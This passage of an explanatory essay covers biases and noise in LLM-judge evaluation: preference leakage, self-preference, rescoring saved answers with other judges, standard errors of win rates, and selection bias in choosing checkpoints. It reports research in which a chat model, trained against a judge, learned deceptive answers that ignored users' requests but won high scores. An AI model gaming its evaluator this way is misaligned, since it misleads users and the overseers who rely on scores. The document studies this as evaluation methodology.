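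On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's on 55.1% of the prompts. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student on only 36.8%. To calculate the leakage score, Li and colleagues take the average win rate that the two judges give each student, and ask by what proportion the student's own teacher exceeds it:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{55.1-45.95}{45.95}+\frac{63.2-54.05}{54.05}\right)=18.4\%$$

When the students are about equally good, this score nearly equals the gap between the judges in percentage points, here 18.3. The next table gives the scores for this pair of students, averaged over both benchmarks.

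| Relation between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the original judges in the "same series" test, more than a third of the leakage remained. Switching between GPT-4 versions, as AlpacaEval did, may therefore reduce a shared-judge effect without removing it.

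These students imitated text that their judge had written, whereas GPT-4's main contribution to UltraFeedback was its scores. Li and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to Zephyr's case. They first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, then had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and ran DPO on each set of labels. The leakage score averaged only 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. When they put examples in the model's prompt instead of training on them, the score was −2.7%, so a few points in either direction may be noise.

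A score of 2.7% corresponds to a gap of about 3 points between the two judges. Leakage of this size could explain some, but hardly all, of the 9 points that the 70B Tülu 2 gained on AlpacaEval in its first two DPO epochs. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues compared two students with each other rather than with a fixed baseline, and they did not report scores after each epoch.

Leakage was also not universal. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen 2.5 14B, while every pairing that included Gemini scored between 16% and 28%. Perhaps neither GPT-4o nor Llama favours its own student, or perhaps both favour the same kinds of response. Human verdicts on 100 of the AlpacaEval prompts suggested that Gemini had the strongest bias towards its students and Llama the weakest.

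Much of the effect seems to come from style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time. So the students picked up distinctive habits, and a judge can apparently reward those habits without knowing where they came from.

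In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect and did not find it. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models as coaches for dental hygiene students, on 1,000 to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to those of GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew. Of 14 comparisons (seven criteria for each of two models), three showed a clear change in the predicted direction and six showed one in the opposite direction. No criterion showed the predicted change in both models.

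This null result is useful but not strong. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6.1 Sol is a poor control because it scored unusually on several criteria. Their test can also detect only leakage that grows with more data. If 1,000 examples were enough to teach the models Claude's style, all of the leakage would have been present from the start and the test would have missed it.

### A judge's preference for its own writing

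Preference leakage differs from self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. Self-preference cannot directly raise Zephyr's win rate, because the judge did not write Zephyr's answers. If anything, it should lower Zephyr's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also wrote the baseline's answers.

A GPT-4 bias towards its own writing could still have affected the training labels. UltraFeedback sampled four of 17 models for each prompt, so GPT-4 should have scored one of its own responses for about a quarter of the prompts. Ivison and colleagues report that GPT-4's responses had the highest average score in the dataset, at 4.50, compared with 4.48 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.14 for the best model from outside OpenAI. If GPT-4 overrated its own responses, UltraFeedback marks too many of them as chosen, and DPO pushes models towards GPT-4's style.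 But GPT-4 was also among the best models of 2023, so its high average does not prove bias.

Research on self-preference has the same difficulty, and results from 2026 conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids part of the problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. On medical questions, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them. The size of the effect varied a lot, but every judge favoured its own answers, even those whose answers were among the weakest. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge favours a related model than human labellers do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. The result was positive for most judge-model pairs.

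On the sceptical side, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because it didn't understand the question. The paper argues for first measuring how often the judge picks an equally bad answer from another model of similar ability, and counting only the excess over that rate as self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which contain no trace of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection.

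*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found no same-family preference when judges applied a fixed list of criteria. If anything, judges from each of two families scored the other family's answers slightly higher. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work from the same year that found same-family preference despite such criteria. Self-preference probably depends largely on style, which would fit the rewriting experiment by Li and colleagues. Style can easily affect AlpacaEval results, since the judge sees free text and chooses the answer it prefers overall.

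### Rescoring saved answers with other judges

The most direct way to isolate $g$ is to change the judge and nothing else. For a model like Tülu 2, this would take four steps:

1. Save the answers of the checkpoints after each epoch, along with the baseline's answers.
2. Have GPT-4 compare them as usual.
3. Have judges from unrelated families compare the same answers, with the same instructions and in the same order.
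4. Calculate the gain from one epoch to the next separately for each judge.

The gain measured with an unrelated judge is $q+c+h$, where $h$ comes from that judge's own peculiarities. Nothing in the training pushed the model towards those, so $h$ should be close to zero, and the difference between the two gains is roughly $g$. If the gain were 4 points with GPT-4 and 2.5 with the other judges, about 1.5 points would be specific to GPT-4. The comparison uses gains rather than win rates because a strict judge may give every checkpoint a low win rate and still show the full improvement.

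Random errors by the second judge can also shrink a gain, even without a shared-judge effect. Suppose the second judge has the same preferences as GPT-4 but gives the wrong verdict on a random tenth of the prompts. A true win rate of $w$ then appears as $0.1+0.8w$, so a gain of 4 points shrinks to 3.2. To check for this, one can train a control model on human labels for the same number of epochs. If the control's gain shrinks by the same proportion under the second judge, random error is the likely cause.

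Several teams already rescore answers this way, although they compare training methods rather than epochs. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), GPT-4.1 rescored answers that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had already judged. The proposed method still led on all four benchmarks, beating its main rival by 13 points on AlpacaEval 2. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Because the panel and the training judge apply the same criteria to the same answers, any gap between their scores must come from the judges.

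The second judge has to come from outside both the tested model's vendor and the labeller's family. *CoEval* (2026) excludes judges from the tested model's vendor, which prevents self-preference but would allow GPT-4 to judge Zephyr, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4's labels. If the results of Li and colleagues are typical, replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 might show no gap where Gemini would show a large one, which is a reason to use several judges.

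The test's main weakness is that $c$ cancels out. If judges from different families all overrate the same feature, they will all confirm a gain that comes from it. For example, Soumik found the preference for markdown in models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. Common training data may be one reason for such overlap. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) keeps its training and test judges strictly apart, but acknowledges that the two models probably learned from much of the same web text and so share assumptions.

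In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the source of truth, trained smaller judges on its labels, and then trained chat models to score well with those judges. Some of the judges gave only a score, and gpt-oss-120b rated the chat models trained on them lower and lower as their training scores rose. Switching to a different judge would have exposed this failure.

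Other judges reasoned before scoring. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on one of them got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b by learning to produce deceptive answers that didn't do what the user had asked. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard and ranked above much stronger models. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge from another developer would also have scored the deceptive answers highly. But GPT-4.1 confirmed an improvement that did not exist, even though the model never had access to its preferences.

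## How noisy a win rate is

If a team repeated an entire experiment, from training to judging, it would get a somewhat different win rate even with an unbiased judge. A gain between two epochs can therefore be partly or wholly luck. At least five things could turn out differently in a repeat, and the usual standard error covers only some of them. (A standard error estimates how far a score typically lies from the value it would have with unlimited data.)

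| Source of variation | What could turn out differently | In the usual standard error? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Another 805 prompts might suit the model better or worse | Yes |
| Sampled answers | The model picks its words partly at random | Yes |
| Judge's inconsistency | The judge might reverse its verdict on the same two answers | Yes |
| Judge's version and other settings | A provider updates GPT-4, or a team allows longer answers | No |
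| Training seed | Another random seed changes the order of the training data | No |

Differences between prompts, randomness in the sampled answers and the judge's inconsistency all make results vary from prompt to prompt, so a single evaluation is enough to estimate their combined effect. A new judge version or training seed can shift the results on many prompts in the same direction, and detecting that shift takes more than one evaluation.

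### The standard error of a win rate

On the original AlpacaEval, a prompt counts as 1 if the judge prefers the tested model's answer and as 0 if it prefers the baseline's. Suppose the model wins with probability $p$. A win then lies $1-p$ above the average and a loss lies $p$ below it, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

Averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root:

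$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.86\times0.14}{805}}\approx0.0122.$$

A win rate of 86% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.22 points, the same standard error that Tunstall and colleagues report for Zephyr after one epoch of DPO. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, in each direction.

AlpacaEval 2 gives fractional scores, for which this formula tends to overstate the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the variance from the individual scores instead. He also splits it into two parts:

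$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\text{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the average score the model would get on a prompt over many attempts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result around that average. Only the $\sigma^2$ term shrinks when the model answers each prompt more than once. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this term makes up two thirds of the total variance. Two answers per prompt then reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. The standard error has to be computed from each prompt's average score, because counting repeated answers as separate prompts would make it too small.

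Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always gives the same answer, is not a good substitute. Miller shows that this can turn a prompt the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, which increases the variation between prompts and can change the average score.

The judge's inconsistency belongs to the second part too. The AlpacaEval documentation reports that single verdicts by its GPT-4 judge differed from the judge's most common verdict in 14.6% of cases, even at temperature zero. Shuffling the order of the answers was one cause. For human annotators, the figure was 34.3%. At the judge's rate, inconsistency alone would add a random error of about one percentage point to a win rate on 805 prompts. The error was probably smaller for Zephyr, which won so often that few of its comparisons can have been close. Running the benchmark again on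 the same answers won't reveal this error, because the software stores each verdict and reuses it.

### Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt

In practice, two checkpoints answer the same prompts, and prompts that are easy for one are usually easy for the other. If the set happens to contain many easy prompts, both win rates rise and the difference between them hardly changes. The simplest formula for the standard error of that difference, $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$, is correct when each checkpoint answers its own random set of prompts, so with shared prompts it usually gives too large a value.

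Miller therefore recommends subtracting the two scores on each prompt and computing the standard error of these differences $d_i$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d_i)}{n}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}$$

The symbol $\rho$ stands for the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores across prompts. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the error.

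As an example with invented numbers, suppose the judge compares checkpoints A and B with the same baseline on 805 prompts:

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | 660 | 32 |
| **A loses** | 64 | 49 |

A wins 692 prompts (86.0%) and B wins 724 (89.9%), so B leads by 32 prompts, or 4.0 points. Only the 96 prompts with different outcomes contribute to the lead. For these, $d_i$ is 1 or −1, and for all others it is 0. The variance is thus $96/805-0.040^2\approx0.118$, and

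$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.118}{805}}\approx1.21\text{ points}.$$

The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 1.62 points. The lead is 3.3 standard errors with pairing and 2.5 without it, so comparing the checkpoints prompt by prompt gives stronger evidence from the same data. This only requires keeping the individual verdicts.

Even with pairing, small gains are hard to detect. With a standard error of 1.21 points, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.4 points. Detecting a 2-point difference equally often would take about 2,300 prompts.

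In AlpacaEval, 150 prompts were enough to distinguish 74 of 78 pairs of models in a paired test. LMSYS (2024) reports that on Arena-Hard, 87.4% of pairs among 20 models had non-overlapping confidence intervals. But both results are for separate models, which usually differ from each other more than two checkpoints from one run do.

A team can also measure the noise directly by having one checkpoint answer all the prompts twice and comparing the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Any difference between them must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

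### Zephyr's gain after the first epoch

Tunstall and colleagues report AlpacaEval scores for three stages of Zephyr's training. The last two columns follow from their standard errors and the unpaired formula.

| Stage | Win rate | Standard error | Gain over previous stage | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 85.65% | 1.23 | – | – |
| One epoch of DPO | 86.07% | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
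| Released model, three epochs | 90.60% | 1.03 | 4.53 | 2.8 |

The first epoch made no detectable difference on AlpacaEval, and nearly all of the improvement appeared after it. If the one-epoch model and the released model were equally good, a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors in either direction would arise in about one of 200 comparisons. A paired test isn't possible because the paper doesn't give verdicts for individual prompts, but if the correlation were 0.45, as in the example above, the gap would be about 3.8 standard errors. Variation among prompts, sampled answers and verdicts doesn't readily explain the gain, unless the released model was one of many candidates and scored highest by chance.

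The second epoch of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 looks similar. Interconnects reports a 4-point gain, which is about three unpaired standard errors at win rates above 90%. The marginal change in the third epoch is well within the noise.

However, this calculation assumes that the same judge scored both Zephyr models under the same conditions. Tunstall and colleagues don't say which version of GPT-4 they used, or whether they used the same one for both models. If the version changed between evaluations, that could explain part of the gain.

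### The same model with a different score

The released Zephyr model illustrates this risk. It originally scored 90.60% on AlpacaEval, but 86.3% when the Tülu 2 paper (Ivison et al.) re-evaluated it with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. The 4.3-point drop is about as large as the gain from the two extra epochs.

The judge's version may not explain the whole drop, because Ivison and colleagues also generated new answers. They allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer and set no special stop sequences, which are strings of text that end an answer when they appear. AlpacaEval's own limit was 2,000 tokens, and Tunstall and colleagues don't give their settings. Luck in sampling the new answers may also have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 2.7 unpaired standard errors on its own.

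Three other models can be matched across the two papers, and their scores changed by very different amounts:

| Model | Tunstall and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 90.60% | 86.3% | −4.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 92.66% | 94.5% | +1.8 |
| Xwin-LM 70B, version 0.1 | 95.57% | 95.8% | +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.37% | 83.6% | −5.8 |

Tunstall and colleagues don't name their version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the table, I assume it is the March 2023 version, because that version's MT-Bench score (7.94) is the same in both papers. The papers' MT-Bench scores for GPT-4 differ, so the GPT-4 versions may be different.

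The new set-up was thus not uniformly stricter, so subtracting a constant won't convert one paper's scores into the other's. Zephyr also looks weaker next to Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size, trailing it by 2 points in the first set of scores and by 8 in the second.

Answer length doesn't explain the pattern. Both models lost several points, although Zephyr's answers averaged 2,721 characters in the second evaluation and GPT-3.5 Turbo's only 838. The June version of GPT-4 may have had other preferences that differed from those of the first evaluation's judge. Zephyr may also have sometimes failed to end its answers properly without a stop sequence. Separating these explanations would require having both versions of the judge score the original answers, then having one version score answers generated with both settings.

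None of this shows that the gain from the extra epochs was an artefact, because Ivison and colleagues did not rescore the one-epoch model, which might have lost just as many points. But comparing the 86.07% from one paper with the 86.3% from the other would wrongly suggest that the extra epochs had achieved nothing. Measuring how much a model gained between epochs requires scores from the same set-up.

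### Other seeds and neighbouring checkpoints

Even with a fixed judge and fixed settings, a standard error describes only one trained model. To learn whether three epochs are better than one in general, a team also needs to know how much the result would change if it trained both models again. Wu and colleagues report standard errors for their models trained on UltraFeedback, and state that these errors "do not measure training-seed variability".

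The same paper also reports training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 twice with ordinary DPO on HelpSteer3-Preference, using a different seed each time. The two models had almost identical average accuracy on seven benchmarks with checkable answers, at 58.33% and 58.26%, but they scored 50.12% and 44.36% on Arena-Hard. A gap of nearly 6 points would be larger than many published differences between training methods.

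The seed may not explain the whole gap. With about 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of a little over 2 points, so the gap is less than two unpaired standard errors. The second model also had valid scores for only 443 of its 499 judged answers. Its win rate would have been 50.6% if it had won all 56 missing comparisons and 39.4% if it had lost them all. Two seeds are too few to estimate how much training runs vary, but they show that one run per method is weak evidence for a difference of a few points on Arena-Hard.

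Training ten models per method would give a proper estimate of the noise, but few teams can afford it. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper estimate. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten of which differed only in their random starting parameters and ten only in the order of the training data. For each of a range of benchmarks, they compared the variation between these models with the variation between the last checkpoints of a single run.

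Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy between training runs. Variation over the last checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in the noise from changing the starting parameters, and 86% in the noise from changing the data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore measure a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores of the last $n$ checkpoints, divided by their mean. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models.

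These results come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and from tests without a judge model, so they may not fully apply to DPO. Zephyr's learning rate fell steadily during training, so its last checkpoints should be nearly identical, and comparing them could understate the noise between seeds. A high correlation between the two kinds of noise also doesn't mean they are equally large.

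The method is still useful for comparing epochs. A team can score several checkpoints around the end of each epoch, instead of just one, and compare the averages. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging over checkpoints consistently made their predictions more reliable. If the scores of neighbouring checkpoints vary by 3 points, a gain of 4 points between two single checkpoints is not very convincing.

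### How much noise MT-Bench has

MT-Bench needs a different calculation because each of its 80 questions gets two grades, one for the first answer and one for the follow-up. A model that misunderstands the first part will often fail the second, so treating the grades as 160 independent results would make the standard error too small. If the two grades have a correlation of $\rho$, the correct standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, which is 1.22 when $\rho = 0.5$ and at most 1.41.

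Miller calls the corrected figure a clustered standard error. The correction can be much larger on benchmarks with more questions per group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. For MT-Bench, we can average the two grades for each question and treat the 80 averages as the data. If we assume these averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{80}\approx0.22$.

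This again includes noise from the choice of questions, which partly cancels out when two checkpoints answer the same ones. The paper by Wu and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the remaining noise. They trained 15 versions of Qwen3 4B with the same data and seed, changing only which parts of the DPO computation they skipped to save time or memory. Average accuracy on the benchmarks with checkable answers stayed between 57.7% and 58.3%, so the versions were probably similar in quality, but their MT-Bench scores ranged from 6.43 to 6.89, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

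The difference between two such models then has a standard deviation of $0.13\times\sqrt2\approx0.18$. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between the versions, which would make this estimate too high. All 15 runs also used the same seed, and their judge was MiniMax-M3 rather than GPT-4, so the noise in Zephyr's scores could have been larger or smaller.

Repeated scores sometimes agree much more closely. The released Zephyr model scored 7.34 in Tunstall and colleagues' paper and 7.35 in Ivison and colleagues' paper, even though its AlpacaEval scores in the two papers differ by more than 4 points. The two seeds in Wu and colleagues' experiment scored 6.65 and 6.62. But two close pairs could easily be a coincidence, and the 15 runs are a better guide to how much scores can vary.

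Zephyr's MT-Bench score rose from 7.00 after one epoch to 7.34 for the released model. By the estimate above, this gain is a little less than two standard deviations, so it is suggestive but weaker evidence than the gain on AlpacaEval. Noise alone can easily produce differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between single checkpoints.

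## Why the best-scoring checkpoint is overrated

Suppose a team scores ten checkpoints and reports the highest score. If the judge is unbiased and the team makes no mistakes in the evaluations, each score is right on average. The highest of the ten is still too high on average, because a checkpoint is more likely to come first if it was lucky. This overstatement is called selection bias.

### How much luck the highest score contains

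The bias is easiest to calculate for $k$ checkpoints that are all equally good. Let each score be the true win rate plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. Measured in units of $s$, the highest error lies below some value $t$ only if all $k$ errors do, which has probability $\Phi(t)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the highest error, and its mean is

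$$c_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} t\;k\,\varphi(t)\,\Phi(t)^{k-1}\,dt,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The best score therefore exceeds the truth by $c_k s$ on average.

| Number of checkpoints $k$ | $c_k$ | Overstatement if $s=1.5$ points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

A team that picks the best of ten checkpoints, each scored with an error of 1.5 points, can expect to report an improvement of 2.3 points where there is none. This bias grows slowly after the first few checkpoints, and three produce more than half the bias that ten do.

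Because all checkpoints answer the same prompts, they share some of their luck, and the shared part has no influence on which one comes first. If any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the overstatement shrinks to

$$c_k\,s\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.45$, the overestimate falls from 2.3 points to 1.7. It equals $c_k$ times the paired standard error of the difference between two checkpoints, divided by $\sqrt2$. For a paired standard error of 1.21 points, the overestimate is 0.7 points for the best of three checkpoints and 1.3 for the best of ten. The luck that the checkpoints share remains in every score as ordinary error.

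### Zephyr's grid of epochs

Tunstall and colleagues trained models with different combinations of SFT and DPO epochs and scored them on MT-Bench. The scores ranged from about 6.98 to 7.26, and the highest came from the combination they released, one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO.

If all the models in the grid were equally good, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be $2c_k s$. With noise of 0.1, this is 0.25 for six models and 0.30 for nine, so the observed gap of 0.28 is about what equally good models would produce. The noise may well have been larger. A standard deviation of 0.13, as in the 15 closely related runs by Wu and colleagues, would produce a gap of 0.33 to 0.39.

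This agrees with Nathan Lambert's remark that such differences are often thought to be noise. He adds in Interconnects that research labs commonly go with the highest score quickly.

So the grid leaves open whether extra epochs help. If two more epochs of DPO really raised the MT-Bench score by 0.2, and each score had noise of 0.1, a comparison of two single models would reach significance at the 5% level only about 29% of the time. A steady rise from one epoch to the next would add little evidence, since three equally good models would score in ascending order one time in six by chance. Tunstall and colleagues reported that longer DPO training did harm after extra SFT epochs, but that result is also uncertain, because no two models in the grid differ by more than 0.28 on MT-Bench.

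A lucky score should fall when someone measures the winner again, but later evaluations of Zephyr give conflicting results. The paper's main results give the released model 7.34, above the best score in the grid, and Ivison and colleagues found almost the same value. But Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, measured only 7.02, practically the 7.00 that Tunstall and colleagues report after one epoch of DPO. The later evaluation also used GPT-4 as the judge, but possibly a different version, so we can't attribute the drop to luck alone.

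Selection is a poor explanation for Zephyr's gain on AlpacaEval, where the released model scored 4.53 points, or 2.8 standard errors, higher than the one-epoch model. Suppose Tunstall and colleagues had trained nine equally good models, including the one-epoch model, and picked the one with the highest AlpacaEval score. Each of the other eight would have about a 0.25% chance of beating the one-epoch model by that much, so the chance that at least one would is no more than about 2%. They also show the grid only for MT-Bench, which suggests that AlpacaEval played a smaller part in the choice, if any. A change in the judge's version between the two evaluations is a more plausible alternative to a real gain than selection is.

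### An inflated score and a wrong choice

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score can make the published number too high, which misleads anyone who compares it with other numbers. The team may also release a worse checkpoint than it could have.

If two checkpoints' true win rates differ by 0.5 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 1 point, the worse checkpoint gets the higher score with probability $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31% of the time. Each such mistake lowers the true win rate by only half a point, so the average loss is about 0.15 points. If the true gap were 3 points, the worse checkpoint would score higher about once in 700 comparisons. Noise therefore causes wrong choices mostly where they matter little. The reported score is most inflated in these same cases, when the candidates hardly differ.

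A team can correct the reported score by shrinking it towards the average of all the candidates. Let $y_i$ be the score of checkpoint $i$, $\bar y$ the mean of all the scores and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true win rates. The best estimate of the checkpoint's true win rate is then

$$\hat q_i=\bar y+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y_i-\bar y).$$

Scores vary because the checkpoints really differ (variance $\tau^2$) and because the measurements are noisy (variance $s^2$). The real fraction of the total variance is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, and on average the same fraction of any checkpoint's lead is real. If $\tau$ is 0.5 points and $s$ is 1.5, the fraction is $0.25/2.5=0.1$, so a checkpoint that leads the average by 3 points is probably only 0.3 points better than the average.

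By the same formula, the best of ten such checkpoints would be expected to lead the average by about 2.4 points, of which 0.24 would be real. The team would still have been right to pick the highest score, because an arbitrary checkpoint would have been worse on average. But it should expect nine tenths of the lead to disappear on new prompts and with a new training run.

One has to estimate $\tau$, usually by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores. With few checkpoints, this estimate is rough. The scores in Zephyr's grid are spread no wider than noise alone would produce, so the estimated $\tau$ is close to zero and the formula would remove nearly all of the best model's lead. But the grid is too small to rule out real differences as large as the noise, in which case half the lead would remain.

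Shrinking scores towards a common average also treats the checkpoints as interchangeable. That is questionable for successive epochs of one run, where there may be good reason to expect a trend. If there is, it makes more sense to fit a line or smooth curve to the scores and shrink each score towards it.

### Selection with a biased judge

So far we have assumed that the judge is noisy but unbiased. If it also overrates some checkpoints, for instance because their answers are longer, picking the highest score favors checkpoints that benefit from this bias as well as those that were lucky.

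Suppose the true quality of ten checkpoints varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The amount by which the judge overrates each one also has a standard deviation of 1 point and is independent of quality. The next table splits the best-scoring checkpoint's average lead into its parts, first with noise of 1.5 points and then with unlimited prompts, which remove the noise.

| Noise | Winner's lead | From quality | From judge bias | From luck |
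|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 3.17 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| None | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |

More prompts remove the luck and lead to a better choice, raising the winner's true quality from 0.75 to 1.09 points above average. But the part of its lead that comes from the judge's bias rises just as much, because the bias has more influence on which checkpoint wins when the scores are less noisy. Adding even more prompts would never bring the reported lead of 2.18 points down to the real 1.09, because the same judge scores them all.

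Choosing a checkpoint this way is a form of best-of-$n$ sampling, with whole models in place of single responses and the judge as the proxy. Ten candidates are only weak optimization, so selection alone is unlikely to cause the kind of severe decline Gao and colleagues produced. But training may already have pushed the later checkpoints towards the judge's preferences. In that case, picking the highest score will tend to favor long training even where quality has stopped improving.

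### Comparing methods at their best settings

Papers on new training methods often report each method at its best number of epochs and learning rate. For example, when Cho and colleagues compared Bounded-DPO with other methods on UltraFeedback, they trained with two learning rates for up to three epochs and evaluated every method at its best combination. They don't say which data they used to choose these combinations.

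If each method had six configurations and the choice depended on the reported benchmark, every score would be too high by up to $1.27s$. When two methods have the same noise and the same number of tries, this inflation cancels out of the comparison on average. The comparison becomes unfair when one of these conditions fails:

- **Different numbers of tries.** If a new method gets ten configurations and the baseline gets one, the new method leads by $1.54s$ even if the two are equally good. With $s=1.5$, that is 2.3 points.
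- **Different amounts of noise.** If one method's results vary by 2 points between runs and another's by 1, the first leads by 1.27 points when each reports the best of six. A less stable method then looks better because it is less stable.

New methods often come with an extra setting to tune, which gives them extra tries at a good score. In Bounded-DPO, that setting is $\lambda$, which limits the rejected response's influence. Cho and colleagues tried several values on IFEval and GSM8K. Their headline results, on the same two benchmarks, use $\lambda=0.5$, which did best on both. But Bounded-DPO beat ordinary DPO at every value they tried, so its advantage doesn't depend on picking the best one.

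The paper's full comparison on the small Qwen model covers eight preference methods, with total IFEval scores ranging from 25.25 for DPO to 27.15 for Bounded-DPO. Accuracy on the stricter measures in that total is typically about 20%, which has a standard error of 1.7 points on 541 prompts. Even if half the error variance were common to all the methods, the scores of eight equally good methods would typically span more than 3 points, compared with the 1.9 points reported. The order of the eight methods is therefore largely uncertain.

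### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection bias concerns Chatbot Arena, where people vote instead of a judge model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants of a model on the site under anonymous labels and could then publish only the best result. By the researchers' count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

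To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which ran the site by then, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct. The intervals extend about 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score and 15 for the difference, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. But this kind of noise causes selection bias. A provider that publishes the higher of two such scores overstates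 its model's score by about 6 points on average, whether or not the two differ significantly.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect with many variants. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated rise of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another, a rise of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that the simulation just draws scores from a normal distribution whose variance the researchers chose. The results depend heavily on that choice. By the formula for $c_k$, a rise of 100 points with ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points among the scores, while a rise of 50 points with 20 variants requires only 27.

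LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Since $c_{50}=2.25$, this corresponds to an error of about 5 points in each score, less than half the error in the Aya-Vision experiment. At that level of noise, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 10 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, calls the difference negligible. Whether 10 points are negligible depends on how close together the leaderboard's scores are. The 17-point difference between the identical copies put them four places apart.

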